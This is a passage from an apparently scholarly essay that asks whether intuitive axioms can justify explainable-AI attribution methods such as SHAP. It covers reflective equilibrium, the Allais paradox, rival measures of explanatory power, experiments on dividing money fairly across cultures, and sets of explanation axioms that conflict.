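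The problem arises for explanations even without exotic groups. A developer may find the null-player axiom obvious, while an auditor finds it just as obvious that an explanation should mention race if the model relies on a proxy for it. If each builds axioms from their own intuitions, they will get different axioms, and neither can settle the disagreement by repeating that theirs are intuitive.

One solution is to let each group have its own rules. Weinberg and colleagues find this preposterous for reasoning, since it could mean that rich and poor people ought to form their beliefs by different standards. It is less preposterous for explanations, because a developer and an auditor want to know different things. But it means giving up the claim that the axiom applies to every acceptable explanation.

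*Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* summarizes Cappelen's 2012 book, which argues that this debate rests on a false assumption, namely that philosophers rely on intuitions. Cappelen looked for three signs of such reliance in well-known thought experiments and found none: a special feeling of obviousness, a judgement based only on understanding the concepts, or a claim that supports others while needing no support itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson summarizes the case studies as showing that thought experiments have various other uses, such as pointing out something that a theory has to explain.

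Cappelen thinks that judgements about cases usually come from knowledge we can't immediately put into words. He uses Saul Kripke's example of a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". The man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. We can tell because we know a great deal about how people use names, and if pressed, we can offer bits of argument. For example, people would blame the man for saying false things about Feynman, so he must be talking about Feynman. A critic can attack that argument by denying that blame is a guide to what a name refers to. Cappelen says the same is true of general principles.

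Reading the literature on axioms this way is useful because it lets us check a bare appeal to intuition. For example, the argument for giving zero to the phone brand in Dana's loan application is that the model never uses the brand, so the brand could not have changed the score, and an explanation should report what changed the score. With the argument written out, we can see that the auditor rejects only its last step.

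Cappelen's account also suggests that people judge better on matters they have experience with. People have spent their lives giving and hearing reasons for refusals, and they probably know a lot about this that they can't easily state. They have no comparable experience of dividing a neural network's output among hundreds of inputs. Their sense of what a refused applicant deserves to hear therefore seems a better guide than their sense of whether attributions should be additive.

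### Adjusting axioms to cases

When a general rule conflicts with a judgement about a case, one of them has to change. Nelson Goodman, writing about logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), proposed that we amend a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end point of this adjustment reflective equilibrium. Philosophers distinguish a narrow version, which adjusts only rules and judgements about cases, from a wide version, which also brings in background theories.

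Honegger's separability axiom, which requires different explanations for any two cases that differ, shows how the procedure works. The axiom seems wrong when the cases differ only in features that the model ignores, so we might amend it to cover only differences in features that the model uses. Suppose that the model gives no further points for income above $200,000, and two applicants earn $210,000 and $220,000. The model uses income, but this difference doesn't affect the score, so requiring different explanations again seems pointless. We could amend the axiom again to require different explanations only if the features affected the two scores differently. This version is much easier to accept, but it rules out far fewer methods.

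In the wide version, we would ask what the explanations are for. An engineer who is debugging may want to know that the second applicant earned more, even if the score was the same, but the applicants probably don't. These purposes may lead to different versions of the axiom. Reflective equilibrium is therefore a good way to find out what someone is committed to, but it does not solve the normativity problem, because people who start from different judgements can reach different conclusions. Weinberg and colleagues add that different forms of the procedure can give different results even from the same starting judgements.

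### Judging an axiom by its consequences

Mathematicians have faced a similar question about the axioms of set theory, from which they derive most other mathematics. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, distinguishes two kinds of support. Intrinsic support comes from the axiom itself, which may seem obvious or seem to be part of what we mean by a set. Extrinsic support comes from what the axiom lets us prove.

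Her most detailed example is the axiom of choice. The axiom says that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a set containing one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking the members. Ernst Zermelo used it in 1904 to prove that every set can be put into an order in which each non-empty subset has a first member. The proof caused an uproar, and in 1908 Zermelo replied with both kinds of support. Mathematicians had been using the axiom for years without stating it, and some of its severest critics had used it without noticing. He thought that only its self-evidence could explain this use, though he admitted that self-evidence was partly subjective. He then listed seven theorems and problems that, in his view, nobody could deal with without the axiom, and said that people could decide objectively whether it was needed.

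Mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice partly because of its consequences. Bartel van der Waerden's textbook *Modern Algebra* (1930) relied on the axiom. His Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the 1937 edition, but other algebraists objected so strongly to the resulting limits on their subject that he restored it in 1950. Maddy concludes that even the axioms mathematicians now consider self-evident were accepted partly because of rough rules of thumb and their consequences.

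Barton, Ternullo and Venturi (2020), in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, doubt that the two kinds of support are so easy to separate. If two mathematicians disagree about what follows from the concept of a set, no method exists for showing which of them is right. The concept has also changed. Many textbooks now motivate the axioms by picturing sets as built up in stages, but this picture fully emerged only after the axioms had been written down. An axiom may seem natural partly because people have become used to it. Venturi (2019), in *On the naturalness of new axioms in set theory*, argues for this reason that a justification of "natural" axioms should consider their history. Similarly, researchers who have used SHAP for years may come to find it natural that attributions add up to the prediction, and their agreement would then be weak evidence for completeness.

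Additivity is the attribution axiom that depends most on extrinsic support, since its main benefit is making the Shapley value unique. That is weaker support than the axiom of choice gets from its consequences. Algebraists already wanted the theorems they would have lost without choice, but a unique attribution rule is valuable only if there should be just one rule, which is part of what the critics dispute.

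Kurt Gödel suggested a more demanding test, which Barton and colleagues quote. We can check a new axiom against consequences we can prove without it. The counterpart for attributions is to check a method on a model simple enough to explain by reading it, such as a sum of points for income and credit history. Getting such a model wrong counts heavily against a method. However, several methods pass this test and still disagree about the more complicated models that people need them to explain.

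The philosopher Mary Tiles objects that judging axioms by their consequences is circular in set theory, because the axioms are supposed to be the foundation for those consequences. In her later work, Maddy takes nearly the opposite view, that an axiom's intuitive appeal has value only to the extent that it goes along with good results. Applied to explanations, Maddy's view would mean judging axioms by how well the resulting explanations serve their users.

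### A plausible axiom that people reject

Decision theory offers a rare case in which researchers tested whether people still accept a plausible axiom after reflecting on it. The statistician Leonard Savage based his theory of rational choice partly on a version of the independence axiom, which he called the sure-thing principle. It says that if two options would have the same result if some event occurred, that event should not affect which one you choose. Few people object to this principle when it is stated abstractly.

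In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some choices. In Savage's later version, you choose first between A and B, then between C and D. The options assign prizes to 100 lottery tickets as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

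Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then D, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel much the same and D pays five times as much. But this pair of choices breaks the axiom. A and B have the same result for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

The conflict also shows up in the algebra. Let $u$ be the value of $500,000 to you and $U$ the value of $2,500,000, with nothing worth 0. If you choose by expected value in this sense, preferring A to B means that

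$$u > 0.10\,U + 0.89\,u, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u > 0.10\,U,$$

whereas preferring D to C means that $0.10\,U > 0.11\,u$. No values of $u$ and $U$ satisfy both.

Savage's own choices violated his axiom when Allais first questioned him. After thinking it over, he changed his choices and concluded that he had made a mistake. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong. Reflective equilibrium permits either response, and Bealer's preference for judgements about concrete cases gives Allais some support.

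In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. However, the sample was small and the choices were not for real money.

An experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people, who were paid according to their choices. At first 41% of them broke the axiom, and about the same share did so after reading the arguments, but many individuals had changed their choices. Of the 60 people who initially broke the axiom, 32 (53%) came to respect it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who initially respected it, 31 (36%) switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. Before the arguments, the violations were split about equally between Allais's pattern and the opposite one.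 Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and 11 broke the axiom in the opposite way.

Whether people accept an axiom depends on how researchers present it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people choose which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, before showing them any decisions. Savage's sure-thing principle was chosen by 83%, and three-quarters of these people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the axiom. So people who read the axiom as a general statement mostly like it and sometimes defer to it, whereas people who read arguments about a particular choice often favor that choice over the axiom. Researchers who propose axioms for explanations nearly always present them as general statements, the format in which the sure-thing principle got more support.

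### Rival axioms for explanatory power

Philosophers of science have themselves tried to derive a theory of explanation from plausible conditions. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, asked how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a piece of evidence $e$. They took the answer to depend on how much less surprising the hypothesis makes the evidence. One of their conditions is that explanatory power increases with the statistical relevance of $h$ to $e$. Another is that adding an irrelevant claim to the hypothesis changes nothing, so "the patient has a cold, and Mars has two moons" explains a cough exactly as well as "the patient has a cold". They proved that their full list of conditions leaves only one measure:

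$$E_{SS}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)}$$

Here $P(h \mid e)$ is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and $\neg e$ means that the evidence is false. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the hypothesis is irrelevant.

Crupi and Tentori (2012), in *A Second Look at the Logic of Explanatory Power*, accepted much of this but objected to one consequence. Suppose a hypothesis makes the evidence more surprising, so that it fails to explain it. Under Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, the failure looks less bad if we add an irrelevant fact to the evidence. Crupi and Tentori thought that an irrelevant fact should not help, and they proved that a different set of conditions leads to measures based on relative distance. Their measure asks how far the hypothesis moves the probability of the evidence towards certainty, or towards impossibility:

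$$E_{CT}(e,h) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(e \mid h) - P(e)}{1 - P(e)} & \text{if } P(e \mid h) \ge P(e) \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(e \mid h) - P(e)}{P(e)} & \text{if } P(e \mid h) < P(e) \end{cases}$$

To see the difference, suppose that half of a clinic's patients have colds, and that 80% of those with colds and 20% of the others have a cough. Both measures give a cold an explanatory power of 0.6 for a cough and −0.6 for the absence of a cough. Now suppose the evidence also includes a fair coin landing heads.

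| What the cold has to explain | Schupbach–Sprenger | Crupi–Tentori |
|---|---|---|
| A cough | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A cough, and heads | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| No cough | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| No cough, and heads | −0.50 | −0.60 |

Both measures score the cold lower for explaining a cough and a coin toss together than for explaining the cough alone, which seems right, since a cold has nothing to do with the coin. They disagree in the last row. Crupi and Tentori's answer seems better, because mentioning a coin doesn't make a cold any better at explaining why someone isn't coughing. But few people have firm intuitions about numerical degrees of explanatory failure, and someone who thinks that irrelevant facts should always pull the measure towards zero would prefer the other answer. Each pair of authors has a theorem, but neither theorem establishes which conditions to start from.

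Schupbach used another source of evidence in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power* (2011). Participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns with different mixtures of colours, and rated how well each urn would explain the draws. Schupbach compared their ratings with several proposed measures, and the one he had developed with Sprenger fitted best. This is better evidence than the authors' own intuitions, because the participants had no theory to defend and the probabilities were known. But it doesn't settle the dispute over the last row. Every ball drawn was relevant to which urn it came from, so the task did not test the effect of adding an irrelevant fact. It also measured how people rate explanations, and people can be systematically wrong about probability.

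### Discovering what an explanation is, or deciding

The arguments so far have assumed that there is a fact about what makes an explanation good, which intuitions can get right or wrong. An axiom could instead be a stipulation about how to use the word "explanation". *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they assume that an explanation exists to be found, and by how they are meant to find it.

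Mattioli and colleagues put plain gradients at one end of a spectrum. The model's output changes at a certain rate as each input changes, and calculus gives that rate exactly. Layer-wise relevance propagation is different, because its inventors defined an explanation as a sum of terms, one for each input, that approximates the output. On this reading, the inventors asserted what an explanation is rather than discovering it. Mattioli and colleagues place Integrated Gradients further still from plain gradients, because it explains a prediction only relative to a baseline and its defence rests mainly on the appeal of its axioms. They warn that it may be difficult or even meaningless to use the standards of one approach to validate a method from another.

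Some of their classifications are debatable. They place SHAP among the methods that assume a real explanation exists, seen from a particular viewpoint. But SHAP needs a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does, and the two methods satisfy nearly the same axioms. They reason that SHAP takes its comparison cases from the training data, whereas users of Integrated Gradients often choose an arbitrary baseline, such as a row of zeros. The difference is real, but it concerns the baseline and has little to do with whether the axioms are discoveries.

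The general distinction is still useful because the support an axiom needs depends on whether it is a definition or a claim. If researchers define "attribution" as numbers that add up to the prediction minus the baseline, they need no evidence, and nobody can refute them. But their definition doesn't support the claim that a refused applicant needs an attribution in this sense. Researchers go wrong when they introduce an axiom as a definition and later treat it as a finding, for example by rejecting a rival method as a bad explanation because its numbers don't add up.

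Definitions can be better or worse even though they can't be false. Schupbach and Sprenger, for example, wanted to replace a vague everyday notion with a precise one that is close enough to the original to take its place. Intuitions have a legitimate role in such a project because they show whether the new concept has drifted away from the old one. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add that as long as the field has no widely accepted definition of explainability, only a purpose can connect a technique to the real world. They also distinguish what counts as an explanation from which explanations are good for a particular reader, two questions that researchers tend to confuse. The first is conceptual and doesn't require a study of users, while the second is partly empirical and does.

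### Persuasive explanations and accurate ones

Freiesleben and König also warn that intuition can do harm. Many papers suggest that a method works by showing a heat map that highlights the parts of a picture a person would look at. If researchers keep adjusting their methods until the results look right, they will get explanations that fit human expectations whether or not they fit the model. In Freiesleben and König's terms, such a method offers a justification (good reasons for a decision) when it should offer an explanation (the actual reasons). This mistake is most dangerous when the model is bad, because a convincing heat map will then hide the fault that the explanation should have exposed.

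A defender of intuition can reply that we have to start from some judgement. Freiesleben and König say that an explanation should be faithful to how the model reached its decision. This is plausible, but no experiment established it, and they would have to defend it by appealing to what we want from explanations or what we mean by "explanation". Bealer would say that they are using intuitions as evidence, and Cappelen would say that they are drawing on what they already know about giving reasons. Either way, they rely on a starting judgement themselves, so they can't object to starting judgements in general.

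Their objection is much stronger against some judgements than others. Someone who judges that "the heat map should cover the dog's face" is already assuming that the model used the face. The judgement that "an explanation should name the features that the model used" might be wrong about what people need, but it can't conceal what the model did, because we still have to examine the model to find out which features it used.

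Some axioms are harder to classify, such as Honegger's stability axiom, which says that similar cases should get similar explanations. Following it can misrepresent the model, even though it sounds like a requirement on explanations alone. If a method gives similar explanations for payments just below and just above a fraud detector's cut-off, it makes the detector look more gradual than it is. Customers might well find those explanations more reasonable than accurate ones, and they would have no way of learning that a difference of a dollar or two had decided the outcome.

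## Do people share the intuitions behind the axioms?

Researchers who call an axiom intuitive usually expect other people to find it intuitive too. Most tests of this expectation are experiments on dividing money, which is what Shapley's axioms were about before anyone applied them to models. If individuals disagree about an axiom, it is unclear whose intuition should count. If cultures disagree, the axiom may be a local custom. And if people's judgements change with the purpose of an explanation, the axiom may be right only for some purposes.

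### Dividing joint earnings

Suppose three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. The first and second could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None can perform alone. The Shapley value divides the $900 into $400, $300 and $200. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, put this problem to 85 people at Brown University. The average answer was about $374, $296 and $231, which lies between the Shapley value and equal shares.

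In two other versions of the experiment, people divided real money among three fellow participants. In one, with 89 deciders, the recipients earned objects by answering quiz questions, and combinations of these objects were worth money. In the other, with 112 deciders, the recipients received the same objects at random. The deciders gained nothing by choosing one division over another. They had to hand out the whole amount, so the experiment did not test completeness.

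The null-player axiom fared worst. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing to any group. The axiom gives the third recipient nothing, but most people gave this recipient something. (The musicians version multiplied all the amounts by ten.)

| Version | Gave the null player nothing | Split equally | Chose a mix of equal shares and the Shapley value | Null player's average share of the total |
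|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 35% | 41% | 16% | 19% |
| Random objects | 30% | 51% | 12% | 22% |
| Musicians | 27% | 26% | 41% | 16% |

Symmetry did much better. On average, recipients who contributed equally got nearly equal amounts, even when de Clippel and Rozen set aside the deciders who had split the money equally. This result slightly overstates the support for symmetry, because they had already excluded 12 of the 286 deciders for dividing the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable.

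Additivity held for the averages but rarely for individuals. Two games were identical except that one included an extra $30 that the recipients could earn only if all three were together. If people would divide that $30 equally, additivity requires each recipient to get $10 more. In the quiz version, the recipients' average amounts rose from $17.70, $11.42 and $10.88 to $27.71, $21.57 and $20.72, almost exactly as the axiom requires. But among people who split the money unequally in at least one of the two games, only 17, 14 and 24 people in the three versions met the condition exactly. Exact equality is a strict test, though, because people round their answers and make mistakes.

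De Clippel and Rozen prove that in games of this kind, any rule that meets completeness, symmetry and additivity must be a mix of the Shapley value and equal shares:

$$x_i = \delta\,\phi_i(v) + (1-\delta)\,\frac{v(N)}{3}$$

Here $x_i$ is what player $i$ gets and $\delta$ is the weight on the Shapley value. A null player gets $(1-\delta)\,v(N)/3$, which is zero only if $\delta = 1$. So people who accept the other three axioms but reject the null player axiom can reasonably choose any mix. The weight that best fitted the average choices was 0.37 in both versions with real money and 0.61 for the musicians. In the $60 game, a weight of 0.37 predicts $12.60 for the null player, close to the actual averages of $11.34 and $13.00. People apparently gave more weight to contributions when the story was about professionals selling a service, even though the games differed only in the size of the amounts.

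Nobody in these games could earn anything alone. Many features can change a prediction by themselves, as Dana's income does, so games with solo earnings match attribution more closely. D'Eon and Larson (2020) used such games in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, in two experiments with 75 and 74 American workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional video game players, Alice, Bob and Charlie.

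In one game, Alice could earn 20 alone, and Bob and Charlie could earn 5 each. Alice and Bob could earn 60 as a pair, Alice and Charlie 30, and Bob and Charlie 45. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 25 each and Charlie 10, because Bob earns more with Charlie than Alice does, which makes up for his earning less alone. In this game and others like it, most participants chose a division between equal shares and giving Alice everything. They seem to have given much more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does.

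This led people to violate additivity. D'Eon and Larson raised all three solo earnings by 5, kept the total at 60 and changed nothing else. Because the change treated everyone alike, additivity, completeness and symmetry together require the same division as before. In comparisons of this kind, only 58% of the divisions stayed the same, and most of those came from people who split the gold equally every time. People followed the null-player axiom even less often, giving a null player nothing in only 11% of divisions. Symmetry again held in most divisions (87%).

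Participants also mostly respected a weaker condition, that a player who adds at least as much as another player to every group should get at least as large a share. It held in 89% of the divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second. But it is too weak to determine which method to use, because equal shares and the Shapley value both satisfy it.

Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, accept that some Shapley divisions may seem unfair and try to change people's minds. Their method splits a game into smaller games whose divisions people perceive as fair, then shows that the smaller games add up to the original. This explains well where the numbers come from, but it assumes additivity, so someone who thinks each small division is fair could still reject the total.

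### Agreeing with an axiom and liking an explanation

The experiments on money did not cover explanations. Kapteijns (2023) asked people about explanations for *Evaluating as a human*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, but in only 12 interviews. Half of the participants had experience with machine learning. The interviews covered six axioms, three from published evaluation methods and three that Kapteijns derived from social science.

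All 12 people agreed with fidelity, which requires an explanation to match the model's actual reasons, and with contrast, which requires it to address why the model did not predict something else. Only five thought it important that an explanation be compact, and only four that it cover many cases. People with and without experience differed most over distinctiveness, which requires explanations to focus on unusual causes. All six with experience agreed with it, but only one of the six without experience did. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but a difference this large makes it hard to claim that distinctiveness is obvious to everyone.

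Some of the agreement may also have come from people using the same words to mean different things. When Kapteijns asked what makes a good explanation, people with and without experience both said that it should rest on true facts, but those without experience meant facts about the world and those with experience meant facts about the model. The difference matters whenever a model has learned something false. If a lender's model treats a harmless habit as a sign of risk, an explanation can't give a reason that is both sound and the one the model used.

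Kapteijns then had participants rank explanations that SHAP had produced for short texts, such as spam messages and product descriptions. The axioms they had endorsed did not predict which explanations they preferred. For compactness and distinctiveness, participants seemed to prefer explanations that scored low. The scores may be the problem, since Kapteijns devised them for the thesis and other measures might have predicted the rankings. Participants' comments suggest another reason. They liked explanations that put heavy weight on words they associated with the topic and disliked those that put weight on punctuation. They were comparing the explanation with their own reading of the text, which shows whether the model relies on the same words they would, but not whether the explanation is faithful.

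### Sharing in three societies

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared how children in three societies divide what they have earned together. The study tested 155 children aged 4 to 11. Of these, 56 lived in Germany and 45 belonged to the ǂAkhoe Haiǁom, a Namibian community that lives partly by gathering food and highly values equality. The other 54 were Samburu, from a herding society in Kenya where elders make most decisions about resources.

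In one experiment, pairs of children used magnetic rods to fish cubes out of two tanks. In the main condition, the researchers had secretly made some cubes harder to lift, so one child caught nine and the other three. The pair then got 12 sweets and divided them with no adult in the room. Each cube was worth one sweet whoever caught it, so the Shapley value gives nine sweets to the child who caught nine cubes and three to the other.

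In 52% of the German pairs, the more successful child got exactly nine sweets, which was also the median. Among the Haiǁom the median was seven, so the children rewarded the better catch but stayed close to equal shares. Among the Samburu, the more successful child got more than half in only 46% of pairs, about what chance would produce. When the experimenter caught the cubes and handed them out nine to three, the median in all three societies was an equal split, so the children were not just copying the number of cubes.

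The researchers conclude that basing shares on merit is not a universal intuition. In terms of Shapley's axioms, the children's game is the sum of two smaller games. In one, the first child earns nine sweets and the second adds nothing, and in the other, the second child earns three and the first adds nothing. Anyone who accepts completeness, the null-player axiom and additivity must therefore divide the sweets nine to three. The typical Haiǁom division, seven to five, is a third of the way from equal shares to the Shapley value. Divisions by the American adults in de Clippel and Rozen's experiments with real money were about as close to it, while the German children's division matched it. The American adults and German children therefore differ about as much as the German and Haiǁom children do. The tasks were far from identical, but this comparison is a reason not to attribute the whole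 difference between the German and Haiǁom children to culture.

These divisions are also hard to treat as judgements of fairness, because the children were dividing sweets between themselves and each had an interest in the result, whereas de Clippel and Rozen's deciders had none. Even when both children had caught six cubes, only 6 of 27 Samburu pairs split the sweets equally, compared with 24 of 26 German pairs. This could mean that Samburu children have a different idea of fairness or, as Schäfer and colleagues suggest, that they have little experience of dividing things because elders usually do it. Schäfer and colleagues also think that some principles are probably universal, since it is hard to imagine a culture that rewards laziness over hard work.

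### Explaining in different cultures

People in different cultures may also want different kinds of explanation. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on psychological experiments in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by internal causes, such as a person's beliefs and character. People in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited external causes, such as social norms and economic circumstances. For example, one person might explain a bank robbery by what the robber wanted, and another by his economic hardship.

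Peters and Carman argue that most explanations of AI systems are of the internal type, because they cite the factors the model used. Feature attributions are of this type. Completeness, symmetry and the null-player axiom govern how credit is shared among the model's inputs, so using them assumes that the reader wants an explanation in terms of inputs. Some refused applicants may prefer to hear what rule the lender was following, or what usually happens to people in their position. An attribution can satisfy every axiom without including either.

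This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments concerned explanations of human behaviour and people may expect something different from a machine. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies of AI explanations published up to July 2022. None compared how people respond to internal and external explanations, and in 94% the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results.

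Only 107 of the studies reported where their participants came from. Of these, 81% sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, and 8% sampled only people from elsewhere. Yet 70% of the 107 contained conclusions about users or people in general. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because Peters and Carman counted any paper with at least one such sentence. Even so, narrow sampling limits the earlier evidence. Lundberg and Lee, for example, recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, where about 80% of workers are American, according to research that Peters and Carman cite. The match between SHAP and those participants' answers is therefore weak evidence about people elsewhere.

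### An intuition that crosses borders

Some intuitions seem to be shared across cultures. Later researchers failed to reproduce the differences in intuitions about knowledge that Weinberg and colleagues reported in 2001. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) asked people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States about Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but is right only by luck, like the driver in Bealer's poodle example. People in all four countries tended to deny that the characters had knowledge. Machery and colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, extended the test to 24 sites and 17 languages, and people again shared the intuition. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has argued more generally that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

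The stability has limits. In Gettier cases, people are less likely to credit a character with knowledge if the character's evidence only seems good than if it really is good. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, found that this effect was fairly robust, but some of their results differed between the two countries.

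The Gettier results show that people on different continents can share an intuition that few of them have put into words. However, people everywhere get constant practice in judging who knows what, and almost none in dividing a prediction among features. The Gettier intuition is also a judgement about a particular story, whereas an axiom is a general rule. The closest counterpart for explanations would be a judgement about one case, such as that a letter refusing Dana a loan should not cite her phone brand if the model never used it. People may well share that judgement across cultures and still disagree about an axiom such as additivity.

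### Different uses

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked whether people want different things from an explanation when they use it for different purposes. They surveyed 35 experts on AI explanations and 32 people with investment experience, who stood in for the users of an AI investment tool. Both groups rated how important 12 criteria were for each purpose, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the combined ratings for four criteria. Faithfulness means that the explanation is true to how the AI works. Stability means that it stays consistent for similar cases, much like Honegger's axiom. Coverage means that it includes everything the AI uses, or that it applies to many of the AI's outputs. Liao and colleagues call this "completeness", but they don't mean that attributions add up to the prediction.

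| Criterion | Finding out what the AI can do | Making a decision | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Coverage | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |

The importance of coverage varies most across contexts. Coverage matters a good deal to auditors, who have to check the whole model, and much less to someone making a single decision. Stability ranked first of the 12 criteria for learning about a subject but seventh for making a decision. This makes sense, because someone learning general patterns needs explanations that carry over from one case to the next, while someone making one decision mostly needs to understand the case at hand.

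Faithfulness is the only one of the four criteria rated above 4 for every purpose, which suggests that people want it whatever the explanation is for. But the ratings don't show that people would treat it as an axiom, which would rule out any unfaithful explanation, however clear. People who rate faithfulness at 4.1 may still accept a less faithful explanation if it is easier to follow, and one expert said that leaving out some details could help newcomers.

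The experts and the users mostly agreed. For making a decision, experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions highest, but it came seventh among users. Users cared more about explanations tailored to their own needs. Both groups gave fairly low ratings to coherence with what the reader already knows. Yet Kapteijns's participants favoured explanations that highlighted the words they expected, so people may underestimate how much their expectations affect which explanations they like.

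The survey also asked each expert about one of five applications, including loan decisions and medical diagnosis, and the ratings did not differ significantly between applications. This could mean that the purpose of an explanation matters more than the field. But with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. It also recorded opinions about imagined situations, and people who actually depend on an explanation may care about other things.

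### From dividing money to explaining a model

Most of the detailed evidence about particular axioms comes from experiments on money, and it may not apply to models. People who give a null player $10 may be acting out of kindness, or may think that everyone in a group deserves something. Neither reason applies to a feature such as phone brand. When researchers repeated Lundberg and Lee's sickness-score task with an irrelevant third symptom, the human pattern of answers gave that symptom zero. So people may reject the null-player axiom when paying workers but accept it when explaining a score. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same numbers twice, once as a group's earnings and once as a model's predictions, and ask them to divide the total each time.

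The violations of additivity are harder to dismiss. Kindness doesn't obviously explain why participants changed their divisions when everyone's solo earnings rose equally. They may have judged each player's contribution mainly by what that player could do alone. If so, people could easily judge features the same way, and would then tend to misread Shapley values for features that work mostly in combination with others. A less worrying possibility is that participants looked at the solo earnings because these were the simplest numbers in the table, and would have chosen differently with more time or help.

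Disagreement undermines the claim that an axiom is too obvious to need an argument, but it does not show that the axiom is wrong. The participants in these experiments never heard an argument for the axioms they broke, whereas in the experiments on Savage's axiom, many people changed their choices after reading one. People may also disagree because they want explanations for different purposes, in which case each may be right about their own. Additivity and the null-player axiom clearly need an argument, at least where people are dividing rewards. Symmetry needs one less, though the Samburu results leave some doubt about how widely people respect it.

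Even if people agree on an axiom, they could all be wrong. Kapteijns's participants disliked explanations that gave weight to punctuation, and most readers would probably agree. But a spam filter may well have learned to rely on exclamation marks, and an accurate explanation would then have to give them weight. Agreement is also weaker evidence if people got their intuitions from the same source. All six of Kapteijns's participants with machine-learning experience endorsed distinctiveness, and they may have learned to value it from the same literature.

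## Do the plausible axioms fit together and pick out one explanation?

Even if everyone agrees that each axiom on a list is plausible, the axioms may not pick out a single explanation. There may be no explanation that satisfies them all, or several that do but disagree with one another. Judging the axioms one at a time reveals neither problem, and both occur in published lists.

### Axioms that cannot all hold

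Alice, whose loan application was rejected because of her income, might reasonably want a counterfactual explanation that meets four conditions: success, non-triviality, feasibility and novelty. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can meet all four. Only an empty explanation can satisfy both feasibility and novelty, but non-triviality rules out empty explanations. A method that meets these three conditions must therefore give Alice no explanation, which violates success.

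Amgoud and Cooper list six other sets of axioms that conflict. Three of the axioms in these sets are new here, and all three concern whether the facts cited in an explanation change the decision. Sceptical validity requires that the decision change whatever values replace the cited facts. Strong validity requires that anyone with the cited facts get a different decision. Weak validity only requires a different decision when we put the cited facts into this one case and leave everything else unchanged. Success is not in the table because it belongs to every conflicting set.

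| Conflict with success | Why |
|---|---|
| Non-triviality, coreness | For some decisions, the people who get them have no fact in common. |
| Feasibility, sceptical validity | In some cases, no present facts are decisive in this way. |
| Feasibility, weak validity | Putting facts into a case that already has them changes nothing. |
| Novelty, strong validity | In some cases, no new facts guarantee a different decision. |
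| Non-triviality, equivalence, feasibility | Two people with the same decision may share no facts for a common explanation to cite. |
| Non-triviality, equivalence, novelty | People with the same decision may between them have every possible value, so nothing is new to all of them. |

The conflict between novelty and strong validity is the least obvious. Imagine a lender that approves people who have either a mortgage or a car loan, but not both. An applicant with neither wants to know what would guarantee approval. Neither a mortgage nor a car loan would, because the lender refuses people who have both. Only weak validity allows any advice, such as getting a mortgage and changing nothing else.

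A method that never explains anything satisfies the eight axioms other than success, since it produces no explanation that could break them. Dropping success therefore removes every contradiction, but it doesn't help Alice, because her other three conditions together rule out every explanation for anyone.

Rule-like explanations based on a sample of cases have the same problem as counterfactuals. Amgoud and colleagues had already found five minimal sets of conflicting axioms for them. In one set, feasibility and success conflict with coherence and irreducibility. Irreducibility shortens explanations by removing every fact that the sample doesn't show to be necessary. But the shorter two explanations are, the more likely some third person fits both, and coherence forbids this if they explain opposite decisions.

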